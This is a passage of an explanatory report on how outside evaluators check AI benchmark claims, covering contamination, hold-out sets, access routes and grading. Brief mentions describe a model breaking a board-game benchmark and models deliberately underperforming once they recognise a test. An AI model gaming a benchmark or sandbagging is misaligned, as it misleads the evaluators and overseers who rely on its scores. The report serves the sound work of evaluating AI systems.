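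If a developer and an outside evaluator used the same version 1 problems, the errors lowered both scores, and a large difference between them still needs an explanation. The errors may even have hidden part of the difference. With a third of the problems impossible to get right, a true difference of 15 points would show up as 10. The faulty answers therefore do not explain why OpenAI and Epoch AI got such different results for o3.

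Any FrontierMath score now needs a version number, because an unchanged model could score 20 points higher on version 2 than on version 1. Readers can learn almost nothing by comparing a claimed score on version 1 with an outside score on version 2.

Comparisons between held-out and shared problems are also less reliable than they looked. If Epoch AI's 20 held-out Tier 4 problems contained fewer errors than the 28 that OpenAI had, a model would do better on the held-out ones for that reason alone. If they contained more errors, it would do worse on them, which would look like contamination. Rerunning the comparison on version 2 would avoid most of this problem, but the sample would be even smaller.

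### How the set wore out

Epoch AI described Tier 4 as a set of short research projects, some "potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades". The private set is dated 1 July 2025. That month xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% on it, although connection errors affected eight of the 48 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on version 2 and GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Part of the rise from 38% to 88% comes from the corrections, but the models had also improved quickly. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on the tier as recently as early 2026.

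By 12 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%, and AI had solved every problem in the tier at least once. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models now score too high for it to distinguish between them. This happened three months after Epoch AI corrected the tier.

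The score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems and is hard to attribute to OpenAI's access. Epoch AI had withheld 20 Tier 4 problems from OpenAI, and at least 13 of them remained after it removed seven problems. If the division stayed the same in version 2, a model that missed only one problem solved at least 12 that Epoch AI had never given to OpenAI. By this point the hold-out set had provided good evidence that the model's ability was real.

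Tier 4 will be much less useful for evaluating the next model. Astra's 97.6% is only four problems above Fable 5's 88%, and no later model can beat Astra by more than one. The held-out problems also stop working as a test for contamination, because if a model can already solve nearly every problem, training on the answers could barely raise its score. A much stronger model and one trained on the answers would get the same score. Tier 4 can still check claims about smaller and cheaper models, whose scores have more room to rise.

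Replacing the hold-out set means paying mathematicians again. Their pay is also the main cost of FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's newer benchmark of unsolved problems. Epoch AI alone owns that benchmark and sells access to the programs that check solutions. OpenAI is the only buyer so far, but Epoch AI cannot give it the solutions because nobody knows them.

### Checking other people's tests

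By October 2026 Epoch AI had launched Benchmark Reviews, which audits AI benchmarks and labels them as verified, flawed or lacking enough information. It is meant to be a single, consistent source on benchmark quality. Someone comparing a claimed score with an outside one could then look up whether the benchmark itself was sound, which is hard to judge from a percentage.

Epoch AI has learned about flawed tests from its own benchmarks. In the newsletter that announced the reviews, it also reported that GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break its board game benchmark. But Epoch has a conflict of interest, since it is now grading other organisations' benchmarks, some of which compete with its own.

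The value of a "verified" label will depend on what the reviewers check. FrontierMath would have passed a review of its documents in 2025, since it had expert authors, peer review, strict secrecy rules and a published error estimate of 7%. Finding the errors beyond that estimate required checking the problems themselves, with help from models that were not good enough for the task when the benchmark was new. A review of an equally hard benchmark today could face the same difficulty, and its label would need a date and a version number, just as a score does.

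## Other ways to find problems a model has not seen

A hold-out set like FrontierMath's is expensive to write and has to stay secret. Other evaluators get unseen problems in different ways. ARC Prize keeps some of its puzzles more secret than others. MathArena and LiveCodeBench use problems newer than the model. Scale AI, a data company, wrote a new version of a well-known public test, and two of Epoch AI's newer benchmarks consist of problems that nobody had solved.

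Testers need these methods because they mostly can't find out whether a model has trained on a test's problems. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination from a model's internal activity, cites an earlier method that scored 54 and 52 when a text had appeared in the training data once or twice, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Developers can miss contamination even in their own data. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), a model's developers disclosed that they had accidentally trained it on reworded questions from GPQA, including the Diamond set. Their software had chosen material by label, and GPQA's only file carries the default label "train". The developers tracked benchmark scores during training but saw no suspicious jump. Outsiders found the questions by looking through the training data, which the developers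 had published.

### Puzzles with three levels of secrecy

ARC Prize's first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one grid turning into another, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People write all the puzzles, and each has a different rule.

ARC Prize has three kinds of puzzles. Anyone can download the public ones. It sends the semi-private ones to companies' models and reserves the private ones for its own competition, where entries run without internet access. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private puzzles.

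ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives the first results on semi-private puzzles, most of which were lower than those on public ones. The program that had won the 2020 competition solved 39% of the public test puzzles and 17% of the semi-private ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 21% and 14%. ARC Prize could not say how much of the difference came from exposure to the public puzzles, because those puzzles may also have been easier.

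ARC Prize already had hidden puzzles ready, so it could test o3 in time for OpenAI's announcement in December 2024. The table combines the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) with those it published on 22 April 2025, six days after OpenAI released a different version of o3.

| Model and setting | ARC-AGI-1, 400 public puzzles | ARC-AGI-1, 100 semi-private puzzles | ARC-AGI-2, 120 semi-private puzzles |
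|---|---|---|---|
| December preview, 6 samples per puzzle | 82.8% | 75.7% | – |
| December preview, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 91.5% | 87.5% | – |
| Released o3, low effort | – | 41% | 1.9% |
| Released o3, medium effort | – | 53% | 2.9% |

The problems and grading in the December test were independent of OpenAI, but OpenAI chose the two levels of computing, the higher about 172 times the lower. At the later price of o3-pro, the semi-private run would have cost $456,000 at the higher level and $2,680 at the lower. OpenAI had trained the preview on puzzles that ARC Prize publishes for people to learn from, so this was not a leak of the test. But ARC Prize had no version trained without those puzzles for comparison, so it could not say how much they had helped.

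Hidden puzzles can also lose their value without a leak. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. If the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a developer can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train on those, which raises the model's score even if it gets no better at unfamiliar tasks. Chollet and colleagues believe this has happened to both benchmarks, though they can't say how much it raised scores or whether anyone did it on purpose.

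ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden tasks in its third benchmark unlike the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games without instructions, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two of them could finish. A model's score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. The best frontier model scored 0.5% at release.

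When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra about six months later, ARC Prize again checked the new model and published its own scores the same day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. The new benchmark was therefore already close to saturation with the second set-up. The standard run cost about $26,000, above the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

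To detect exposure, ARC Prize watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. A shrinking gap can mean that the semi-private puzzles have leaked too, but o3's gap shrank from 7 points to 4 just because the model had more computing power. The gap is even harder to interpret for ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize designed the public games to be easier than the hidden ones, yet its current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

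### Problems newer than the model

A model cannot have trained on a problem written after its training ended, so evaluators can use new problems instead of secret ones. MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, began by using new mathematics competitions. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models between a few hours and a few days after each competition. They ran more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions for about $2,000 in API fees. This was cheap partly because the organisers had already written the problems and checked that they were original.

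New competitions can also reveal whether models have trained on problems from old ones. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school competition, using contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models did better than expected on the 2024 problems, often by 10% to 20%, and QwQ-Preview-32B did about 40% better. The differences were much smaller for HMMT, a less famous competition that developers are less likely to have in their training data.

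But a new problem can still resemble one a model has seen. Eight of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and one of the 30 from HMMT had similar versions online before the competition. Most were easy, and Balunovic and colleagues found that they did not affect the overall results.

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) had earlier used dates in the same way for programming problems in *LiveCodeBench*. They collected 511 problems published on three contest websites between May 2023 and May 2024, and labelled each with its contest date so that a tester can use only those published after a model's training data ends. On problems from the website LeetCode, scores fell sharply after August 2023 for DeepSeek's model, after October 2023 for GPT-4o and after January 2024 for Codestral. If the contests had simply become harder, all three models' scores should have fallen at the same time.

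LiveCodeBench grades a program by running it on test cases, about 17 per problem. LeetCode does not release its hidden tests, so Jain and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write code that generates test inputs. Grading this way takes little effort, but a faulty program can pass if none of the generated inputs triggers the fault.

Dated problems have a drawback for checking a new claim, because a newly announced model is newer than almost all of them. If the developer doesn't say when the model's training data ends, LiveCodeBench uses the release date, so there are no usable problems on the first day. Someone who wanted to test the December 2024 version of o3 on a new AIME would have had to wait until February.

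MathArena has since shortened the wait. It retired competition problems because models had become too good at them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement, ArXivMath, which takes new questions every month from recently published research papers. A language model reads the abstracts and rejects about 95% of them, then writes a question from the full text of each remaining paper. It also checks that the paper supports the answer and that the question doesn't give the answer away. A person then reviews the questions. An edition takes about $100 in model fees and a day of human work. The August 2026 edition had 57 questions, 25 of them from papers that had settled an open problem.

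The answers are online from the start, so MathArena runs the models without internet access and retires each edition after three months. It finds that a model almost always scores about the same on editions from before and after the model's release, which suggests that contamination is small. A language model writes the questions, which could introduce bias, but across 28 models, ArXivMath scores correlate at 0.95 with scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4, which mathematicians wrote. This is good evidence that the two tests rank models similarly, though it doesn't show that every ArXivMath answer is right.

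The monthly schedule depends on steady funding, and MathArena skipped July 2026 because it could not afford to create the edition and run the models. The questions are also becoming easy for the best models. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 90% to 97% of them correctly in each of the August, September and October editions.

### A new version of an old test

In 2024 Scale AI checked GSM8K for contamination by writing a second test, GSM1k, that was as similar to it as possible (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021.

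Human annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Reviewers checked each of the 2,108 problems they produced, and then other annotators solved it without seeing the intended answer. Zhang and colleagues threw out any problem where the answers differed, which left 1,419. A final audit reduced these to 1,375, and they kept the 1,205 whose answers best matched those in GSM8K in size. Having a second person solve every problem is practical for school arithmetic, but was too expensive for FrontierMath.

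To make sure that the new problems were not harder, Zhang and colleagues tested the match in three ways:

- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and asked them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.
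- Two older models, trained on data from before GSM8K's publication, did about equally well on both.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. A model that solves 80% of GSM1k's 1,205 problems has a standard error of only about one point, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large. Almost every Phi and Mistral model did worse on the new problems. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. But Phi-2, which dropped 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems.

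The frontier models of the time showed little or no drop. Their developers may have kept GSM8K out of the training data, or the models may have been so good at arithmetic that seeing the problems beforehand made no difference. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and Mistral was unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A twin test can therefore show that contamination has not inflated a score much, but it cannot show that the model never saw the original problems.

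GSM1k had to stay private to remain useful. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish it by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. They also kept some spare problems, never sent to any company, in case the others leaked through an API. The best models were already scoring above 95% on GSM8K, so the approach now needs harder problems. AIME 2025 served as a ready-made twin for AIME 2024, with contestants' results replacing Scale AI's matching. *Excess Separability* recommends that benchmark creators release a matched twin with each benchmark, since making one afterwards costs more.

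### Problems that nobody has solved

An unsolved problem has no known answer to leak, so the evaluator can publish the question and still be sure that no model has trained on the solution. The evaluator does need a way to recognise a correct solution, which is sometimes easy. For example, finding whole numbers that satisfy a difficult equation could take years, but a computer can check them in a moment by putting them into the equation.

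FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI launched in July 2026, uses problems of this kind. Mathematicians propose them, a three-person editorial board assesses their importance, and each comes with a program that checks solutions. Epoch AI tests these programs on similar problems with known answers. Some programs accept strong numerical evidence instead of a proof, so a mathematician has to confirm a solution before Epoch AI counts it.

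Some of the problems probably have no solution because the object they ask for doesn't exist. A program can check an object that a model has found, but it can't check an argument that no such object exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives a rough guess that 10% to 40% of the problems are unsolvable in this sense. One problem amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, and mathematicians did not know at launch whether that was possible. While a problem stays open, nobody can tell whether a model failed because the problem was too hard or because it had no solution.

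Epoch AI removes each problem from its benchmark of unsolved problems once someone solves it, and publishes no percentage scores for individual models. The benchmark is therefore a good record of discoveries, but outsiders can't use it to check a developer's claimed percentage.

FrontierMath Erdős does give percentages. Its 68 statements, all open in August 2026, come from the hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose statements that seemed difficult and important. Models have to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Unlike the verifiers in Open Problems, Lean can also check a proof that something does not exist.

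Lean guarantees only that a proof matches the formal statement, which may differ from the problem a mathematician had in mind. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out "greater than 2" when writing it in Lean, a model could disprove the statement by using the number 2 as a counterexample. Lean would correctly accept the disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain unresolved. Features of the language can cause similar mistakes. For natural numbers in Lean, 3 minus 5 equals 0, which can change the meaning of a formula without anyone noticing. An error could also turn the statement into a different and much harder problem, which would be harder to notice because models would keep failing to solve it.

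Fifty of the 68 statements come from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18 and warned in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that they might contain errors. Bloom has since reviewed all 18, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A separate program checks that a model has proved the exact statement it received without adding assumptions. A bug in Lean or the checker could still let a false proof through, but Epoch AI expects this to be extremely rare.

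The 68 statements also overlap a little. Three of them concern how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour, with one statement for each possible number. Proving one of the three would disprove the other two, so a single discovery could add more than four points to a score.

Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. In the first run, which cost about $20,000, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra eventually solved five, for a total of over $220,000. These scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be a huge job in itself. An OpenAI model's earlier solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing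 and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

A benchmark of unsolved problems shrinks as people and models solve them. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI had not yet tested any model with training data recent enough to include these solutions. For later models, it can leave out the solved problems and compare all models on the rest. If it dropped all 17, each remaining problem would be worth about two percentage points.

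If a developer publishes a Lean proof of one of these statements, anyone can check it without access to the model. None of the other designs allows this. The check shows whether the problem is solved, but not how much the developer spent, how many attempts failed or how much people helped. An outsider still has to run the model to find out how often it succeeds.

Hidden puzzles and unsolved problems are ready before the model is, so an evaluator with early access can publish a score at launch. Fresh problems are the easiest to replace. A twin test is the best choice when evaluators doubt the results on a particular public test.

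| Design | Preparation time | Protection from exposure | Cost of grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with levels of secrecy (ARC Prize) | Long: work on ARC-AGI-2 began in 2022 and it came out in March 2025 | Good until the puzzles go through a company's API; weaker if public puzzles are very similar | Very low, since a program does it |
| Fresh problems (MathArena, LiveCodeBench) | Hours to days after a competition, or about a day of review for a monthly set, plus the wait for new problems | Very good for models older than the problems, apart from near-copies; weak for newer models | Low for final answers and code; high for written proofs, which MathArena gave to two human judges |
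| Newly written twin (GSM1k) | Long: annotators wrote 2,108 problems to get 1,205 | Good while the twin stays private | Very low, since a program compares the numbers |
| Unsolved problems (FrontierMath: Open Problems, FrontierMath Erdős) | Weeks for FrontierMath Erdős, which had 50 ready-made statements; longer if each problem needs its own checking program | Complete until someone finds a solution | Very low with Lean; Open Problems also needs a mathematician to confirm each solution |

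## Getting the right model without giving away the test

Most frontier models run only on their developers' servers, so the developer receives every unseen problem an evaluator sends to the model. The evaluator also can't check directly which model is answering. How much either issue matters depends on how the evaluator accesses the model.

### Five routes to a model

The obvious way to test a model that is already on sale is through its public API. The evaluator writes the prompts, supplies the scaffold and decides how many attempts to allow, and a program can send hundreds of problems unattended. But the developer runs the servers and decides which settings outsiders can change. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Epoch AI had repeated API errors while testing it on the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3. It gave up on ten problems after retrying each at least ten times,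 and marked them wrong. The model scored 38%, so the errors probably lowered its score by about one point.

Some products have no API, so evaluators have to type their questions into the same website or app as everyone else. Open-weight models can run on any company's servers, or on the evaluator's own machines if those are powerful enough. For an unreleased model, the evaluator takes whatever access the developer grants.

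| Route | What the evaluator controls | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release access | Whatever the agreement allows, sometimes including safeguards | Every question sent to its servers, and who is testing |
| Public API | Prompts, scaffold, number of attempts and some settings | Every question and response, and the account that sent it |
| Chat website or app | The wording of the question and a choice of modes | Every question and response, and the account that sent it |
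| Another company's servers (open weights only) | Much the same as with an API, plus the choice of company | Nothing, but the host receives the questions |
| Downloaded weights on the evaluator's own machines | Everything, including the exact model file and any further training | Nothing |

The chat route takes the most labour. In work commissioned by Google, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* tested a model that uses a lot of computing on each answer and was available only through the Gemini app. Four employees gave it all 350 FrontierMath problems over several days. For each problem, they recorded the full response, saved the answer as a file and took a screenshot to prove they had selected Deep Think mode. A second employee checked the screenshots. When the app gave no response, they tried again, up to ten times, but nine problems never got a response.

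Deep Think scored 29% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 10% on Tier 4, both records at the time, but these scores are not fully comparable with Epoch AI's others. Epoch AI normally provides its own Python tool and a separate tool for submitting answers, but in the app Deep Think used Google's built-in code execution and web search. Several correct answers also came back in the wrong format. Epoch AI accepted nine of them because it had asked for the format only for its own convenience. Eight of the nine were in Tiers 1 to 3, where they added about three percentage points to the score.

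### What a test run reveals

When an evaluator runs a benchmark through an API, the developer receives the full text of each problem, but not the official answer as long as the evaluator grades on its own computers. So after one API run of FrontierMath, a developer is in roughly the same position as OpenAI is with the 53 problems whose solutions Epoch AI withholds.

A developer that wanted to use the problems would first have to find them among its customers' other requests, which may not be hard. Epoch AI puts the same instructions before every FrontierMath problem, and it publishes them so that readers can see how the test works. Anyone with access to the developer's logs could search for those instructions and pull out the whole set. An evaluator could vary the wording or use an anonymous account, but that would make the test harder for others to reproduce.

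Tests with open-ended answers can give away more. The AI Security Institute grades answers to some of its questions with language models that follow expert-written rubrics. If an evaluator runs such a grader through a company's API, that company receives the rubric as well as the question.

### Promises not to keep the questions

The most common remedy is an agreement that the developer will not keep the questions, as ARC Prize requires for its semi-private puzzles. The AI Security Institute says evaluators need "non-logging guarantees" to protect their tests. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gives outside testers zero data retention "where needed". When Epoch AI tested Deep Think, it used the app's settings to stop Google from storing the conversations or training on them.

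These arrangements protect well against accidents. Without one, test problems might end up in a training set because the developer trains on customers' conversations and nobody thought to exclude the evaluator's account. The arrangements protect less well against a developer that wants the problems, because its server has to process each question to answer it and the evaluator can't confirm that the question is later deleted. A written contract lets the evaluator complain about a breach, but only after discovering it, and evidence of contamination is usually ambiguous. An evaluator that accepts a no-retention agreement is mostly relying on the developer's fear of a scandal and the difficulty of keeping a secret among many employees.

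Secure computing, often called confidential computing, would use hardware to enforce part of this promise. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that the machine's owner can't read, and can issue a signed report that identifies the program inside. A developer would load its model into the sealed area. The evaluator would check the report, then send problems that only the sealed program could decrypt. The model's weights would also stay secret from the evaluator, which matters because few companies would hand them over for a test.

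The evaluator would still have to trust the processor's maker and hope that nobody had found a way to read the sealed memory from outside. Someone would also have to inspect the program, because a signed report only identifies it and would be just as valid if the program leaked the questions by writing them to a log.

### Going around the developer

With an open-weight model, the evaluator can avoid the developer's servers. Epoch AI did this with DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It ran the model on Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, and gave data security as its reason. The same weights can score differently on different hosts, which raised the question of whether Fireworks was running the model properly. On public benchmarks, where secrecy didn't matter, the model did equally well on Fireworks and on DeepSeek's own API.

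Fireworks returned errors very often, so Epoch AI took a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and retried each one until it finished. If it had run the full set and kept only the problems that finished, the score might have been too high, since short and easy problems are probably less likely to run into an error. A random sample avoids this bias but gives a less precise score. For a model that solves about 20% of the problems, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points with 290 problems and 4 points with 100.

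Fireworks still received the 100 problems. It has less reason to misuse them than a developer whose own model is being judged, but Epoch AI was trusting a company either way. Epoch AI also sends its private problems to Google and xAI through those companies' own APIs, and doesn't explain why it treated DeepSeek differently. It may have trusted DeepSeek less, or DeepSeek may have offered worse terms for customers' data.

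An evaluator that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines doesn't have to show the test problems to anyone, but it needs a lot of equipment. A model with 600 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes 600 gigabytes of memory just to load, so it needs at least eight processors with 80 gigabytes each. More ambitious tests, such as those that involve fine-tuning the model, need much more. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. It asked outside experts only to review this work, because few organisations other than the major AI companies had the infrastructure and skills to repeat it.

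Evaluators can download a model only if its developer publishes the weights. The claims that attract the most attention are often about closed models, which evaluators can test only on servers that the developer controls or has approved.

### Which model gave the answers

Even when no test problems leak, an outside score can be attached to the wrong model. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised its rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta's announcement, which the Substack newsletter thezvi quotes, credited the rating to "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

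LMArena's rules did not forbid customised entries, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the entry's name. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta did not mention that the results didn't apply to the freely available model. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder reported that these showed the special version giving long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena wrote in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its rules and added the downloadable version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o.

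The voters were outsiders who did not know which model they were judging, and there is no sign that LMArena counted the votes wrongly. The rating of 1417 was probably a fair measurement of the model Meta entered, but someone who downloaded Maverick because of that rating got a different model. LMArena could correct this quickly because Maverick's weights were public. If Meta had entered a special version of a closed model, outsiders would have had only its writing style as evidence.

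When a model is available both as a download and through a private API, it can be hard to tell whether the two are the same model, as was the case with Reflection 70B. Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced it on 5 September 2024 as a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and called it "the world's top open-source model", according to VentureBeat. Artificial Analysis tested the published weights and found that they did worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B, VentureBeat reported.

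Shumer replied that the upload had gone wrong and that the published weights were a mixture of several models. He then gave a few people access to a version on a private API. Artificial Analysis tested that version too, and the results were impressive, though still below the original claims. In *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*, the Hugging Face user Enigrand reposted Artificial Analysis's warning that it could not verify what it was testing. New weights appeared soon afterwards and did much worse than the model on the private API.

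The Decoder reported that users also found evidence that the Reflection API was sometimes calling Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. If that was happening during Artificial Analysis's test, some of the impressive answers came from another company's model. Artificial Analysis could not rule this out, because an API returns only text. The downloadable weights were more useful evidence, because everyone who tested a given set was testing the same file and could confirm it by comparing the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents. The results showed that none of the weights published by then supported Shumer's claim, regardless of which model was behind the API.

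Google's Deep Think is a less suspicious case. A Google model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, with full marks on five of the six problems, or 83% of the total. Google described the version in the Gemini app as a "variation" of that model. In Google's own tests, the public version scored 61% on the same olympiad, enough for a bronze medal. Google was open about the difference, so people who read the details had no reason to expect gold-medal performance from the public version.

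Epoch AI couldn't check the gold-medal result with the bronze-level model, and it stated clearly which one it had tested. It gave the public version of Deep Think ten attempts at each of two fairly hard problems from the 2024 olympiad, and the model solved neither. The problems had been public since before the model's training data ended, so a correct solution would have meant little. The failures are informative, but only about the version in the app. As with o3, an outsider could have tested the announced model only if the developer had provided it.

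A single name can also cover several checkpoints, versions saved at different points in a model's training. The AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In three of ten attempts, the newer one completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before. The institute reported using a newer checkpoint than in its earlier report. Without that information, readers might have attributed the improvement to a change in the test.

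Evaluators try to distinguish model versions by recording dated names, such as o4-mini-2025-04-16. For a model behind an API, this works only if the developer never changes what the name refers to. An evaluator can check for changes by rerunning a few public problems from time to time, though a small change in the scores would be hard to tell from chance.

To gain time, the AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy" model that is available earlier and resembles the one the company plans to release. It acknowledges that nobody has worked out how similar the two would have to be. The Llama 4 case is a reason for caution, since tuning a model for conversation was enough to change its ranking dramatically.

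### What only a partner gets

The public version of a model is often the wrong one to test for dangerous capabilities. If it refuses to help with an attack, an evaluator learns that the safeguards work but not what the model could do without them. The AI Security Institute therefore asks developers for access that an ordinary account doesn't provide. It asks for two versions of the model, the one they plan to release and a "helpful-only" one that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch other safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model, and talk regularly with the company's own testers about how to get the best performance from it.

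OpenAI has given some outside testers versions of its models with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, access to the reasoning a model produces before its final answer. This reasoning can reveal that a model is doing badly on purpose because it has recognised a test, which would be hard to tell from the answers alone.

In return, testers sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has released treat the outputs of unreleased models, and any work based on them, as confidential. A model counts as unreleased if the public doesn't have that version on the day the tester wants to publish. A tester who had measured something like the December 2024 version of o3 under these terms would have needed OpenAI's written approval to publish the score even after April 2025, because the o3 that OpenAI released was a different version.

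The AI Security Institute also protects confidentiality internally by using code names for companies and for each test of an unreleased model, and by giving access only to named staff. A developer is more likely to hand over a version without safeguards if it believes the version won't leak.

The institute's test of two OpenAI models in late 2026 shows what this access makes possible. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability. It defines this as the level at which a model could, among other things, carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. The institute used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which it had designed to be hard to break into, with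 no planted weaknesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the earlier GPT-6 Astra broke into the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute concluded that this supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. By the Frontier Model Forum's definitions, this was a robustness test, not a replication.

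An evaluator with only a public account could not have checked the rating this way, because the safeguards would have interfered. For the same reason, the result doesn't describe what customers can do with the model, as the institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says in its abstract. Finding out how dangerous the public product is would require a second test with the safeguards on.

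The institute also disclosed that a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes this as a head start and adds that no security team was watching the simulated network. Both conditions made the task easier, so the perfect record probably overstates how reliably the models would succeed against a defended network from the intended starting point. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is some evidence that the network was still a serious obstacle.

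Nobody else can easily rerun the test with the mistake corrected, because they would need the institute's private network and a version of the model that OpenAI doesn't sell. Readers know about the mistake because the institute reported it. If the benchmark and the model had been public, another evaluator might have found it independently.

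## Running the test and grading the answers

An evaluator with sound test problems and the right model still has to decide what to tell the model, which tools to give it, when to stop it and how to grade its answer. Epoch AI publishes all of these choices for FrontierMath.

### One problem from prompt to mark

For the public problem with the twelve-digit answer, for example, Epoch AI sends the model about a page of instructions on tools, limits and scoring, followed by the type of answer it expects (a whole number) and the problem itself. The instructions include advice such as making a plan, summarising progress from time to time and checking the answer before submitting it.

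The model can then reason and run Python code. Each run may last up to 30 seconds and starts from a blank state, so the model has to import libraries and define variables again every time. The model receives only what its code prints, so a run that doesn't print its result wastes tokens.

The model can use up to 1,000,000 tokens. Once it reaches 660,000, it has to submit an answer in its next message. This leaves up to 340,000 tokens for final reasoning, and if the model uses them all before answering, the conversation ends and it scores zero.

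The model submits its answer as a short Python function. For this problem as first worded, the function would be `def answer(): return 281718171540`. Grading is all-or-nothing, so a model that makes one slip at the end of a correct derivation gets the same score as a model that could not start the problem.

### How long to let the model work

Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025. It had first tested the higher limit on GPT-5, whose score rose from 25% to 29%. GPT-5 had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of the problems, so solving all of those would have added only three points. The rest of the gain may be due to chance or to problems on which GPT-5 had to submit early. Epoch AI reran only some strong recent models with the new limit, so the other models' scores on version 1 still reflect the old limit.

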